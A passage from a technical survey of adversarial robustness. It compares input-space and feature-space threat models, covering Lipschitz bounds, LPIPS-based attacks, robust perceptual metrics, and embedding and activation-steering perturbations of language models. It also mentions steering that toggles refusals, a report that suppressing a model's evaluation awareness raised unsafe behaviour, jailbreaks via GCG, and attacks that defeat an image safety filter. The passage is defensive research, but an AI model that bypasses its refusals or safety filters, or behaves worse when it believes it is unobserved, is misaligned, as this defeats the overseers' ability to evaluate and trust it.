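Computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard even for very simple networks, so researchers use upper bounds. The easiest bound to compute multiplies the maximum stretch factors of all the layers. If each of twenty layers stretches distances by at most a factor of 2, the bound is about a million. A head whose prediction is constant over a feature ball a million times wider than the pixel ball probably makes the same prediction for every input.

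The product is exact only if each layer maps its most stretched direction onto the next layer's most stretched direction. For example, linear layers with matrices $\mathrm{diag}(10, 0.1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.1, 10)$ can each stretch a vector tenfold, so the product of their norms is 100. But applying both layers in sequence leaves every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

Barsbey and colleagues reduce this pessimism with a correction factor of at most 1 for neighbouring layers, which measures how well their dominant directions line up. In tests on networks with two hidden layers and weight matrices of varying rank, the resulting bound had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured rise in loss under attack. A bound like this can rank similar networks by vulnerability even if it is too loose to give a useful radius.

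### A linear example

Knowing $L$ exactly does not solve everything, because the smallest ball that contains the reachable features may consist almost entirely of unreachable ones. Let $\varphi(x) = Wx$ with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1,$$

and measure both spaces in the $l_2$ norm. Here $L = 10$, so the feature ball has radius 1. The encoder turns the disc of permitted inputs into an ellipse with half-axes 1 and 0.01. The ellipse touches the edge of the feature ball at two points and fills 1% of its area.

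Moving the features by $(0, 1)$ takes them to the edge of the ball. Exactly one input produces these features, and it differs from the original by 10 in the second coordinate, which is 100 times the pixel radius. A feature-distance bound of radius 1 would permit that input. A real input can therefore produce features that a pixel-space attacker cannot reach.

Suppose the clean features are $(0, 0)$ and the head outputs "yes" as long as the second feature is below 0.5. The pixel-space attacker cannot raise that feature above 0.01, a fiftieth of the threshold, so the output stays "yes". The feature-space attacker can easily flip it. Robustness in the pixel ball therefore does not imply robustness in the feature ball, and adversarial training on the feature ball would try to move a decision boundary that no input in the pixel ball comes near.

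A converse holds at a much smaller radius. The largest ball inside the ellipse has radius 0.01, so a model that withstands every input change of up to 0.1 also withstands every feature perturbation of up to 0.01. The outer radius is 100 times larger, which is the ratio of $W$'s largest singular value to its smallest. Measuring a feature perturbation $\eta$ as $\lVert W^{-1}\eta\rVert$ instead of $\lVert\eta\rVert$ would remove the gap, but this is just the pixel bound in other coordinates.

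If an encoder produces more numbers than it receives, the set of features that real inputs can produce contains no ball of any size. For example, the speech encoder wav2vec 2.0 turns a ten-second recording, which has 160,000 samples at 16,000 samples per second, into a feature matrix with about 384,000 entries. The features of all such recordings form a set with at most 160,000 dimensions in a space of about 384,000, so the set has zero volume. A feature perturbation chosen at random almost certainly corresponds to no recording.

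### When the two sets coincide

For a linear encoder that produces a single number, the reachable set is exactly a ball. Vävinggren, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, use this to prove an equivalence between input and feature perturbations. Principal component analysis, or PCA, compresses a vector $x$ into a few weighted sums of its entries and then reconstructs $x$ from them. With one component, the feature is $\beta\cdot x$ and the reconstruction is $\alpha(\beta\cdot x)$, where $\alpha$ has length 1. For $1/p + 1/q = 1$, they show that

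$$\max_{\lVert\Delta x\rVert_p \le \delta} \lVert x - \alpha\,\beta\cdot(x+\Delta x)\rVert_2^2 \;=\; \max_{|r| \le \delta\lVert\beta\rVert_q} \lVert x - \alpha(\beta\cdot x + r)\rVert_2^2.$$

On the left, the attacker changes the encoder's input while the reconstruction target stays fixed, whereas on the right the attacker adds a number $r$ directly to the feature. By Hölder's inequality, $|\beta\cdot\Delta x| \le \lVert\beta\rVert_q\lVert\Delta x\rVert_p$, so no permitted input change can move the feature by more than $\delta\lVert\beta\rVert_q$. Some permitted change reaches this limit, and multiplying it by factors from $-1$ to $1$ gives every shift between $-\delta\lVert\beta\rVert_q$ and $\delta\lVert\beta\rVert_q$. For $\beta = (3, -4)$ and an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.1, the feature can move by at most 0.7, which the input change $(0.1, -0.1)$ achieves.

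With two components, a single input change has to produce both feature changes at once. Let $\beta_1 = (1, 1)$ and $\beta_2 = (1, -1)$, again with an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.1. Each feature can move by 0.2 on its own, but raising both by 0.2 would require the input change $(0.2, 0)$, which is twice the limit. The reachable changes form the diamond $|r_1| + |r_2| \le 0.2$, which has half the area of the square that would be reachable if each feature could move by up to 0.2 independently.

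Vävinggren and colleagues deliberately use such a box instead of the true reachable set. They want a compression that uses few of the input variables, and say they are not trying to make PCA robust to outliers. If the attacker perturbs the input, the worst change depends on all the components together, so adding a component changes the earlier ones, which does not happen in ordinary PCA. Perturbing each feature independently avoids this problem. The unreachable corners of the box do no harm here, because nobody is going to attack the model.

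### Sensitive directions in trained networks

The linear example stretches one direction a hundred times as much as another, and trained networks can be similarly uneven. Barsbey and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, each with a single hidden layer of 400 units, and added a penalty to one that concentrated the weight matrix's singular values in a few directions, which makes the matrix easier to compress. They then attacked 100 images and compared each perturbation with the 20 input directions that the first layer stretches most. The attacks used all 20 directions on the ordinary network but concentrated on a few of them on the compressible one.

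They also measured the relative distance that each attack moved the features, $\lVert\varphi(x')-\varphi(x)\rVert_2/\lVert\varphi(x)\rVert_2$, which was larger in the compressible network. A relative feature bound includes an attack only if its attack strength $\lambda$ is at least this ratio. The same pixel budget therefore corresponds to different values of $\lambda$ in different networks, and a comparison at one fixed $\lambda$ can be too lenient for the network whose features move furthest.

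An attacker can find these directions without access to the model's internals. On one image, PGD converged on a sensitive direction within six steps, while a black-box attack took about 200 steps.

Larger networks also became easier to attack as they became more compressible. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, an image model, on photographs of house numbers, with a penalty that concentrates the weights in a few neurons. With the strongest penalty, the model's accuracy under an $l_\infty$ attack with a quarter of the usual budget was 8.3%, compared with 38.4% without the penalty. Its accuracy on clean images fell only from 88.9% to 87.5%.

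### Features that can move any distance

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, study the extreme case in which $L$ has no useful limit. In their threat model, an imperceptible change to the input can move the features arbitrarily far, but only within a random low-dimensional subspace that the attacker cannot choose. Unlike a norm ball, this model limits the direction of the movement but not its distance. They suggest that it may also describe visible changes that should not affect the label, such as a change of brightness or contrast.

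They prove that this attacker can defeat any classifier that must always give an answer, however well separated the classes are. For nearly all examples of at least one class, a random direction leads to a different label with probability close to one half or higher.

The proof compares volumes within a ball around the origin, chosen so large that moving its centre to any typical example hardly changes which points it contains. At least one class fills no more than half of this ball. If the attacker starts from an example of that class, a random point in the ball has a different label about half the time or more, and the attacker can reach that point because distance is unlimited.

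A classifier that can answer "don't know" does much better. One such classifier copies the label of the nearest training example if the distance is below a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise abstains. An attacker who can move the features along one line succeeds only if the line passes within $\tau$ of a training example from another class. In three dimensions, if that example is $10\tau$ away, about one line in 200 passes close enough. This chance falls exponentially with the number of feature dimensions, but rises with the number of training examples and the dimension of the subspace the attacker can move in.

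The attacker can still force a refusal by moving the features far from all the training data, which may be enough to disrupt a service. The result also requires sufficiently random directions. Balcan and colleagues extend it to partly random directions. But the sensitive directions that Barsbey and colleagues found come from the network's weights, and nothing ensures that they point away from the other classes.

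### Word embeddings as isolated points

For text, most perturbations of the token embeddings don't correspond to any edit. BERT-tiny, a small language model, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so texts of $n$ tokens produce at most $30{,}522^n$ different embedding matrices. Because this number is finite, each matrix is an isolated point, and in a small enough ball around a sentence's embeddings, the sentence's own matrix is the only one that a text can produce.

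Zhu and colleagues claim that FreeLB's attacker is strictly stronger than one who edits text, because it can change embeddings in ways that no text edit can. But to be strictly stronger, it must also be able to produce every change that a text edit can, and their reason doesn't establish that it can.

With no limit on the perturbation, the embedding attacker can imitate any substitution of words. Under a Frobenius bound of radius $\varepsilon$, replacing words $w_i$ by $w_i'$ at a set of positions $S$ is possible only if

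$$\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S} \lVert e(w_i') - e(w_i)\rVert_2^2} \;\le\; \varepsilon,$$

where $e(w)$ is the embedding of $w$. If every substitute lies at distance $D$ from the original word, the attacker can replace at most $(\varepsilon/D)^2$ words. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, that allows four substitutions at a distance of 0.3 and none at a distance of 0.7.

Insertions and deletions don't fit the model because they change the number of rows in the matrix. Even if we pad every text to the same length, inserting a word near the beginning moves every later word to a new row, and the perturbation can be as large as the sentence.

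*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) computed the $l_\infty$ distance from each token in BERT-tiny's vocabulary to the nearest other token. This was to put the paper's own perturbations in context, which were $l_\infty$ balls around the embeddings with radii of 0.001 to 0.002.

| Distance to the nearest token | $l_\infty$ distance | Multiple of a radius of 0.002 |
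|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.030 | 15 |
| 10th percentile | 0.072 | 36 |
| Median | 0.106 | 53 |
| 90th percentile | 0.134 | 67 |

A ball of radius 0.002 is too small to contain a substitute for any token in the vocabulary. An attacker restricted to this ball is not stronger than one who can swap a single word, because the only option they share is leaving the text unchanged. Useful substitutes may be further away than the distances in the table, since the nearest token in embedding space may not have a similar meaning. The paper says explicitly that its balls describe continuous perturbations, not word swaps.

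FreeLB's radii, mostly between 0.15 and 0.6, limit the $l_2$ norm, so they can't be compared directly with these $l_\infty$ distances. BERT-tiny's embeddings have 128 entries, so the $l_2$ distance between two tokens is between 1 and 11.3 times their $l_\infty$ distance. A neighbour at the median $l_\infty$ distance of 0.106 is between 0.106 and 1.2 away in $l_2$, so FreeLB's balls may or may not contain it. For WNLI, a task about what pronouns refer to, Zhu and colleagues chose a radius of 0.01, which would exclude every substitution in BERT-tiny. They trained larger models, whose embeddings may be on a different scale, and reported no distances between words, so their claim about strength remains untested for those models.

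Continuous attacks often stop working once the attacker rounds them to real tokens. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found this in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) with an embedding that trapped a model in endless reasoning.

### Activations that no prompt produces

The same question arises for activation steering, in which someone adds a fixed vector to the activations in a language model's inner layers at every token to change the model's behaviour. The vector is often the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. In some chat models, a single direction is enough to switch refusals on or off.

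Steering perturbs features directly, and Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no prompt produces the steered activations. Their proof treats the squared distance between one prompt's steered activations and another prompt's ordinary activations as a function of the model's weights. If the model uses smooth activation functions such as GELU, this function is analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of zero volume. So if the activations differ for even one choice of weights, randomly chosen weights have probability zero of making them equal.

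Earlier work had shown that finite training does not create such coincidences. Because there are only countably many prompts, the total probability of a match with any of them is still zero. An attacker could choose a steering vector to match another prompt's activations at one token, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

The theorem rules out only a prompt that exactly reproduces the steered activations. It leaves open whether some prompt comes within a billionth of them, and such a prompt would almost certainly produce the same text. Mishra and colleagues looked for close matches in three open-weight models, first by trying to convert the steered activations back into tokens, and separately by putting many examples before the prompt. The results of both methods were still far from the steered activations, though a better search might find a closer match.

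An attacker who wants a harmful answer does not need to match the activations, because any prompt that elicits the answer will do. Mishra and colleagues conclude only that success at steering a model is not evidence that a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt, and that evaluations should therefore test the two separately.

### Attackers who can write to features

Only attackers who must act through the input are limited to feature perturbations that a real input can produce. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can add any vector to its activations, and so can a developer who runs a closed one. Robustness to real inputs does not protect against these people, and direct feature perturbation accurately describes what they can do.

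Developers also use this access for testing. Mishra and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude 4.5, which gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests. When Anthropic steered the model to suppress its awareness of being evaluated, unsafe behaviour became more common, reaching 8% in one trial.

A norm bound is harder to justify in these cases than the direct access itself. Someone running a model on their own computer has no reason to keep a perturbation small, except that very large ones tend to make the output incoherent. A bound makes more sense when the encoder and the head run on different machines and the attacker can only interfere with the signal between them. In semantic communication, for example, a transmitter sends features over a noisy channel. If the channel carries the feature values as signal amplitudes, the interference energy is proportional to the squared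 Frobenius norm of the perturbation. A limit on the jammer's power therefore limits the Frobenius norm, and the perturbation's strength in decibels has its usual engineering meaning.

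## Perturbing the input and measuring the change in features

A feature-distance bound suits attackers who can't write to a model's features, because every adversarial example it permits is a real image:

$$P(x,\varepsilon) = \{\, x' \in [0,1]^d : \lVert\varphi(x')-\varphi(x)\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Nothing limits the pixels directly, so the set can include a slightly shifted or recoloured copy of $x$ that lies far outside the usual $l_p$ balls. Whether the set matches what people regard as small changes depends on $\varphi$.

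### LPIPS

The best-known choice of $\varphi$ comes from LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It compares the activations that two images produce in several layers of an image classifier. Laidlaw and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. At each position in each layer, divide the list of channel values by its $l_2$ norm, so that it has length 1.
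2. Divide everything in layer $l$ by $\sqrt{w_l h_l}$, where $w_l$ and $h_l$ are the layer's width and height. This stops layers with many positions from dominating.
3. Join all the layers into one long vector $\varphi(x)$. The LPIPS distance between two images is the $l_2$ distance between their vectors.

Suppose the channel values at one position change from $(3, 4)$ to $(4, 3)$. Step 1 turns them into $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, which are 0.28 apart. If the layer has 100 positions and nothing else changes, the LPIPS distance is 0.028. A change from $(3, 4)$ to $(6, 8)$ would give a distance of zero.

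This normalization already scales the bound to the input. Each layer contributes 1 to the squared norm of $\varphi(x)$, unless all the channels at some position are zero. When LPIPS uses AlexNet, an older image classifier, it takes features from five layers, so $\varphi(x)$ has norm $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ for every image. An absolute radius of 0.5 is therefore the same as a relative bound with $\lambda = 0.22$, and multiplying a layer's activations by 10 does not change the distance.

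Because each channel list is normalized to length 1, only the angles between lists matter. An attacker with a radius of 0.5 could turn every list in all five layers by about 13 degrees, or turn one list in 40 by 90 degrees and leave the rest unchanged. As with the Frobenius ball, the attacker can concentrate the change in one part of the input. The normalization also discards the strength of a response, so a change from $(0.01, 0)$ to $(0, 0.01)$ counts as much as one from $(10, 0)$ to $(0, 10)$.

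LPIPS values from different papers are often not comparable. The original version weights the activations to fit human judgements and adds up squared distances, as does the formula in *GreedyPixel* (2025), a paper on a black-box attack. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the weights and do not square the distance. *Property-Preserving Hashing for $\ell_1$-Distance Predicates* (2025) follows a common rule of thumb that two images look similar below 0.2 and clearly different above 0.3. Ignoring the weights, a distance of 0.5 in Laidlaw and colleagues' version would be 0.25 on the squared scale, which is between those two thresholds.

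### Attacks within an LPIPS bound

Laidlaw and colleagues would ideally limit how different two images look to a person. Nobody can compute that, so they use LPIPS in its place and call the result the neural perceptual threat model. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{x'} \; M(x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\varphi(x')-\varphi(x)\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon,$$

where $M$ is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class.

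PGD's usual gradient step and projection do not carry over to an LPIPS bound. The images within a given LPIPS radius form an irregular, possibly non-convex region of pixel space, and no formula gives the nearest point inside it. The best direction for a step also depends on how each pixel affects the measuring network's features.

Their first attack, Perceptual PGD, approximates the network near the current image by its matrix of derivatives $J$, so that a small step $\delta$ moves the features by about $J\delta$. With $v$ for the gradient of $M$, the best step of LPIPS length $\eta$ is

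$$\delta^* = \eta\,\frac{(J^\top J)^{-1}v}{\lVert J(J^\top J)^{-1}v\rVert_2}.$$

In the linear example of the previous section, the encoder stretched one direction tenfold and shrank the other tenfold. If the gradient is $(1, 1)$ and $\eta = 1$, the step is about $(0.001, 10)$, almost entirely in the direction that the encoder shrinks. An attack under a feature-distance bound therefore favors directions that barely change the measuring network's features.

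For a 224×224 colour image, $J^\top J$ would have over 22 billion entries. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid building it by running five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which needs only the products of $J^\top J$ with a few vectors. After each step they bring the image back inside the bound with an approximate projection based on Newton's method, which usually takes two or three iterations.

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, or LPA, replaces the strict limit with a penalty:

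$$\max_{x'} \; M(x') - \mu\max\big(0,\; \lVert\varphi(x')-\varphi(x)\rVert_2 - \varepsilon\big).$$

The penalty is zero inside the bound and grows in proportion to the overshoot. LPA starts with $\mu = 0.01$ and runs gradient ascent, with steps that shrink from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/10$ in LPIPS distance. If the image ends up outside the bound, LPA multiplies $\mu$ by 10. After five rounds, it projects the image back inside the bound if necessary.

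The network that measures feature distance can be the classifier under attack (a self-bounded attack) or a separate network (an externally bounded attack). In a self-bounded attack, the set of permitted perturbations differs from model to model, and making a classifier's features more sensitive can shrink that set. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore use AlexNet to measure distances for evaluation.

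The choice of network for measuring the perturbation greatly affects how much the attack lowers accuracy. One perceptually trained classifier was attacked with a self-bounded radius of 0.25 and an AlexNet radius of 0.5, because AlexNet's distances tend to be about twice as large. Its accuracy was 39.6% or 53.8% under self-bounded LPA, depending on the projection method, and 4.2% or 2.4% under externally bounded LPA.

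### What people noticed

To check LPIPS against human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues showed pairs of photographs to participants recruited online. Each photograph appeared for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, and participants said whether the two were the same or different. The researchers collected about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three strengths each. Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different.

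The table gives results at the middle strength. Success means fooling a classifier that had trained against the same type of attack.

| Attack | Bound | Judged different | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l_\infty$ | 4/255 | 11% | 44.3% |
| $l_2$ | 4.7 | 12% | 59.0% |
| Changes to the JPEG encoding | 0.125 | 16% | 25.2% |
| Small spatial warps | 0.05 | 17% | 34.7% |
| Recolouring | 0.06 | 42% | 30.8% |
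| Perceptual PGD | LPIPS 0.5 | 9% | 68.6% |
| LPA | LPIPS 0.5 | 27% | 98.4% |

Across the attacks and strengths, the average AlexNet distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people judged different. Even an untrained network's LPIPS distance tracked these judgements better than the $l_2$ pixel distance.

The correlation compares averages over whole attacks, so it does not show that the distance is reliable for a single image. The last two rows of the table give a reason to doubt that it is, because Perceptual PGD and LPA had the same LPIPS limit but people noticed LPA's changes three times as often. LPA, the stronger attack, may have come closer to the limit, or it may have found changes whose visibility LPIPS underestimates. Its strength does not depend on conspicuous changes, though, since at half the limit it still succeeded on 76.5% of images and people noticed its changes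 14% of the time.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is ordinary adversarial training with $P(x,\varepsilon)$ as the permitted set. LPA is too slow to run on every batch, so Laidlaw and colleagues use a single run with a rising penalty and no final projection. Some training images end up outside the bound, which would invalidate an evaluation but does not harm training. A self-bounded version needs one more forward pass per attack step than PGD. Training on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, took about five days on four graphics cards.

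The next table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-100 under the middle-strength attacks. An image counts towards "all five" only if the model classifies it correctly under each of the first five attacks in the previous table.

| Training | Clean | $l_\infty$ | $l_2$ | Warps | Recolouring | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $l_\infty$ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
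| $l_2$ | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

Neither PAT model was trained on any of the five attacks, yet each withstood all of them on more than twice as many images as the best alternative. Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by noting that a warp and a faint noise pattern that people find about equally noticeable have very different $l_p$ norms but similar LPIPS distances. One LPIPS radius can therefore cover both, while an $l_p$ ball large enough to include the warp would be too large to train on.

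On CIFAR-10 the cost is easier to see. The tests there omit the JPEG attack.

| Training | Clean | $l_\infty$ 8/255 | All four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $l_\infty$ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4 | 30.2 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

PAT is about 19 or 20 points less robust to $l_\infty$ attacks than a model trained for that attack, and the AlexNet version also loses 15 points of clean accuracy. Self-bounded PAT barely beats training on the worst of the four attacks, but it takes a quarter of the time and doesn't require the trainer to know the attacks in advance.

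These results depend heavily on the radius. When Laidlaw and colleagues lowered it from 0.5 to 0.4 in self-bounded training on CIFAR-10, accuracy against all four attacks fell from 21.9% to 4.9%. When they kept the radius at 0.5 but added the missing projection step, accuracy fell to 5.8%. So much of the benefit came from training on images that exceeded the stated bound.

A wider training set may also explain a surprising result on CIFAR-10. A model trained using PAT with AlexNet withstood spatial warps on 64.5% of images, while a model trained on those warps withstood them on 53.9%. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the size of the warps in training, the warp-trained model's score rose to 76.1%.

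No model came close to withstanding attacks under the neural perceptual threat model. LPA reduced every model's accuracy to below 10%, so PAT succeeds only in preparing models for narrower attacks.

### Bounding changes of style

The style attack of Xu and colleagues limits particular statistics of the features instead of their distance. For each channel of an inner layer, it computes the mean $m$ and standard deviation of the activations over the whole image. The attacker may replace each activation $b$ with

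$$b' = e^{s}(b - m) + e^{t}m, \qquad |s|, |t| \le \ln 1.5,$$

choosing $s$ and $t$ separately for each channel. The mean and the spread can each grow or shrink by a factor of up to 1.5, while the pattern of high and low values stays the same. This is a relative bound on each channel's statistics. When the attacker wants a particular wrong label, the permitted factor is 2.

The decoder that turns the altered activations back into a picture is imperfect, so the final image's features only approximately obey the bound. The attack adds a penalty for the mismatch. On a CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues' method had trained against PGD, Xu and colleagues measured these average changes:

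| Attack | Accuracy | Pixel $l_\infty$ | Pixel $l_2$ | Feature $l_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 41.4% | 0.03 | 1.51 | 41.7 |
| Decoder alone, no attack | 77.4% | 0.19 | 1.85 | 25.1 |
| Style attack | 7.1% | 0.27 | 4.08 | 43.4 |

The style attack moved pixels up to nine times as far as PGD but moved the features by about the same distance. This comparison is less informative than it looks because Xu and colleagues first normalized each channel by its own mean and standard deviation, which removes what the attack is designed to change. With a perfect decoder, the measured feature distance would be zero.

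In a realism test, 110 participants chose the altered picture over the original 41.9% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier on the style attack reduced that attack's success rate only from 100% to 73.3%, and PGD still succeeded 92.7% of the time.

### Bounding each neuron by its quantiles

Changes of style affect the whole picture, so they can be easy to notice. Xu, Tao and Zhang, in *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, aimed to alter local content, such as shapes and textures, by limiting each neuron's change separately. Their first attempt let every neuron move by a fixed percentage of its range, which produced unnatural images. They explain in *D2B* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, that a small change can matter a great deal for one neuron while a change orders of magnitude larger hardly matters for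 another.

They therefore limit the change in a neuron's rank. Let $C_i(u)$ be the share of training images on which neuron $i$ has a value of at most $u$. If the neuron's value is $u_i$ on the original image and $u_i'$ on the altered one, the bound requires

$$|C_i(u_i') - C_i(u_i)| \le \varepsilon.$$

Suppose a neuron's values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A neuron at 0 can move by only 0.25 in either direction, while a neuron at 2 can fall to 1.16 or rise to the largest value in the training data. Adding a constant to a neuron or multiplying it by 10 leaves its ranks unchanged, so these tricks, which weaken absolute and relative bounds, don't affect this one.

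The attacker still changes pixels by gradient steps. A penalty of $10^5 r^{200}$ keeps each neuron within its limit, where $r$ is the fraction of the permitted change that the neuron has used. At $r = 0.9$ the penalty is below 0.0001, and at $r = 0.99$ it is over 10,000. The values in the measured layers should be roughly normally distributed. This rules out ReLU outputs, because ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so changes between negative values are lost.

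The table compares the D2B attack with an iterated gradient-sign attack at an $l_\infty$ radius of about 10/255, both against an adversarially trained ImageNet model. The percentage after D2B is its quantile limit as a share of the average change that the gradient-sign attack causes. The last column gives the range over three measured layers.

| Attack | Success | Pixel $l_2$ | Pixel $l_\infty$ | Largest quantile change |
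|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign | 58% | 14.5 | 0.04 | 0.65–0.89 |
| D2B, 10% | 61% | 6.7 | 0.11 | 0.06–0.09 |
| D2B, 40% | 97% | 21.8 | 0.22 | 0.26–0.35 |

The pixel attack changes no pixel by more than 0.04, yet it can move a neuron's activation from near the bottom of its distribution to near the top. D2B at 40% changes some pixels more than five times as much but keeps every neuron within about a third of its distribution. Participants asked to pick the fake from a pair mistook the D2B image for the real one 36% of the time at the 40% setting and 42% at the 10% setting.

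The quantile bound alone did not make changes inconspicuous. With VGG-16, another image classifier, as the measuring network, some images developed a checkerboard pattern, and people mistook D2B images at the 10% setting for real ones only 13% of the time. Adding a second penalty, which made neighbouring neurons change together, raised that rate to 50%.

### Fooling the measuring network

Mangal and colleagues raised the main objection to feature-distance bounds, which is that an attacker can also fool the network that measures the distance. The checkerboard is a mild example of this problem. The network may assign a large distance to images that look the same, so the bound excludes attacks that nobody would notice, or it may permit changes that anyone would see by assigning a small distance to images that look different.

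Researchers have mostly tested for distances that are too large. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) starts from a reference picture and two distorted copies, one of which is closer to the reference according to both people and the metrics. An imperceptible change to the closer copy often reverses the ranking given by the metrics, but people still judge that copy to be closer.

In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for $l_\infty$ changes of at most 0.05 that maximize the change in features. Nearly all the changed ImageNet-100 validation images were more than 0.5 from their originals in LPIPS. They describe such changes as nearly imperceptible, but 0.05 is about 13/255, and people in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues noticed 39% of $l_\infty$ attacks at only 8/255. They also take the threshold of 0.5 from Laidlaw and colleagues, although their own formula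 squares the distances and weights the channels.

More recent metrics are no more robust. DreamSim combines the features of three large image encoders and agrees with people more often than LPIPS does. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tested it on NIGHTS, a dataset of human judgments about which of two pictures is more like a reference picture. DreamSim agreed with these judgments 96.2% of the time, but an $l_\infty$ change of up to 4/255 to the reference picture reduced this to 0.5%.

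Feature distances that are too small are a worse problem for a threat model than distances that are too large, because they allow images that no longer resemble the original. Croce and colleagues started from a plain grey image and changed it until its features in CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, resembled those of a photograph. The result looked like noise, but a bound on CLIP feature distance could count it as a slight change to the photograph.

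### Robust metrics

One response is to adversarially train the network that measures distance. Ghazanfari and colleagues did this for LPIPS and called the result R-LPIPS. They attacked CIFAR-10 models trained with PAT, using LPA with R-LPIPS as the measure and a radius of 0.5. Accuracy fell to 0.0% for the self-bounded model and 0.2% for the AlexNet-bounded model, compared with 2.1% and 9.8% under ordinary LPIPS. But R-LPIPS tends to give smaller distances, so the same radius allows larger changes, and the paper reports no study of whether people noticed them.

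*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) instead built an encoder with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and trained it to imitate DreamSim. Changing an image by $\delta$ therefore changes its LipSim distance from any other image by at most $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. This bound keeps a tiny change from producing a large distance, but it still allows two very different images to have nearly the same features, since an encoder that gave every image the same features would also satisfy it.

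Croce and colleagues fine-tuned existing encoders. One of their two methods, FARE, minimizes

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 4/255} \lVert\varphi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \varphi(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2,$$

so the new encoder has to give an attacked image nearly the features that the original encoder gave the clean one. The other, TeCoA, uses class labels. The table gives the percentage of NIGHTS judgements on which each metric agreed with people.

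| Metric | No attack | $l_\infty$ 4/255 | $l_2$ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 |
| CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 66.1 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 |

Here adversarial training raised agreement with people even on inputs that had not been attacked. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features with no visible meaning. More attack steps hardly lowered the robust scores, and an attack without gradients was no more effective.

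The robust encoders did much worse on BAPPS, a dataset of small distorted image patches. CLIP with TeCoA fell from 74.1% to 26.8% under the $l_\infty$ attack, well below the 50% expected from guessing. R-LPIPS, which was trained on that dataset, fell from 72.8% to 7.0%. The R-LPIPS paper had reported much smaller drops, but its attacks perturbed the distorted copies instead of the reference picture.

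These metrics also have uses outside threat models. Croce and colleagues built a filter for pornographic images that gives each picture the label of its nearest neighbour among 1,500 examples. Under an $l_\infty$ attack of 8/255, the share of unsafe images that the filter caught fell from 91.6% to 4.2% with ordinary CLIP and from 92.2% to 75.0% with FARE. The attacker knew the encoder but not the examples. The FARE filter was less robust on safe images, where an attack cut the share labelled correctly from 88.6% to 50.6%.

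Robust CLIP is a clearly better basis for a feature-distance bound than ordinary CLIP. When Croce and colleagues repeated the grey-image experiment with it, they got a recognizable picture of the right subject. But such a picture can still look quite different from the original. NIGHTS favours metrics that match images on attributes such as pose, colour and the number of objects, so a metric that does well on it may place two different photographs of similar dogs close together. Anyone using such a metric to define imperceptible changes would have to find a suitable radius by asking people, as Laidlaw and colleagues did for LPIPS.

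## Training on perturbed features and what carries over to real attacks

Several groups train language models to withstand vectors added to their embeddings. Chatbot users can't add such vectors, but the groups hope that the trained models will also withstand adversarial text. The Lipschitz argument supports this hope only if the feature ball contains everything a real attack can produce. For text it rarely does, partly because many attacks insert tokens. Only experiments can show whether the robustness carries over, and the models trained with the Trap penalty suggest that it may not.

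### Continuous adversarial training

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer from a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests. One defence is to generate jailbreaks during training and teach the model to refuse them. The R2D2 method does this with an attack called GCG, but GCG searches among discrete tokens, and each training attack takes about 2,570 passes through the model.

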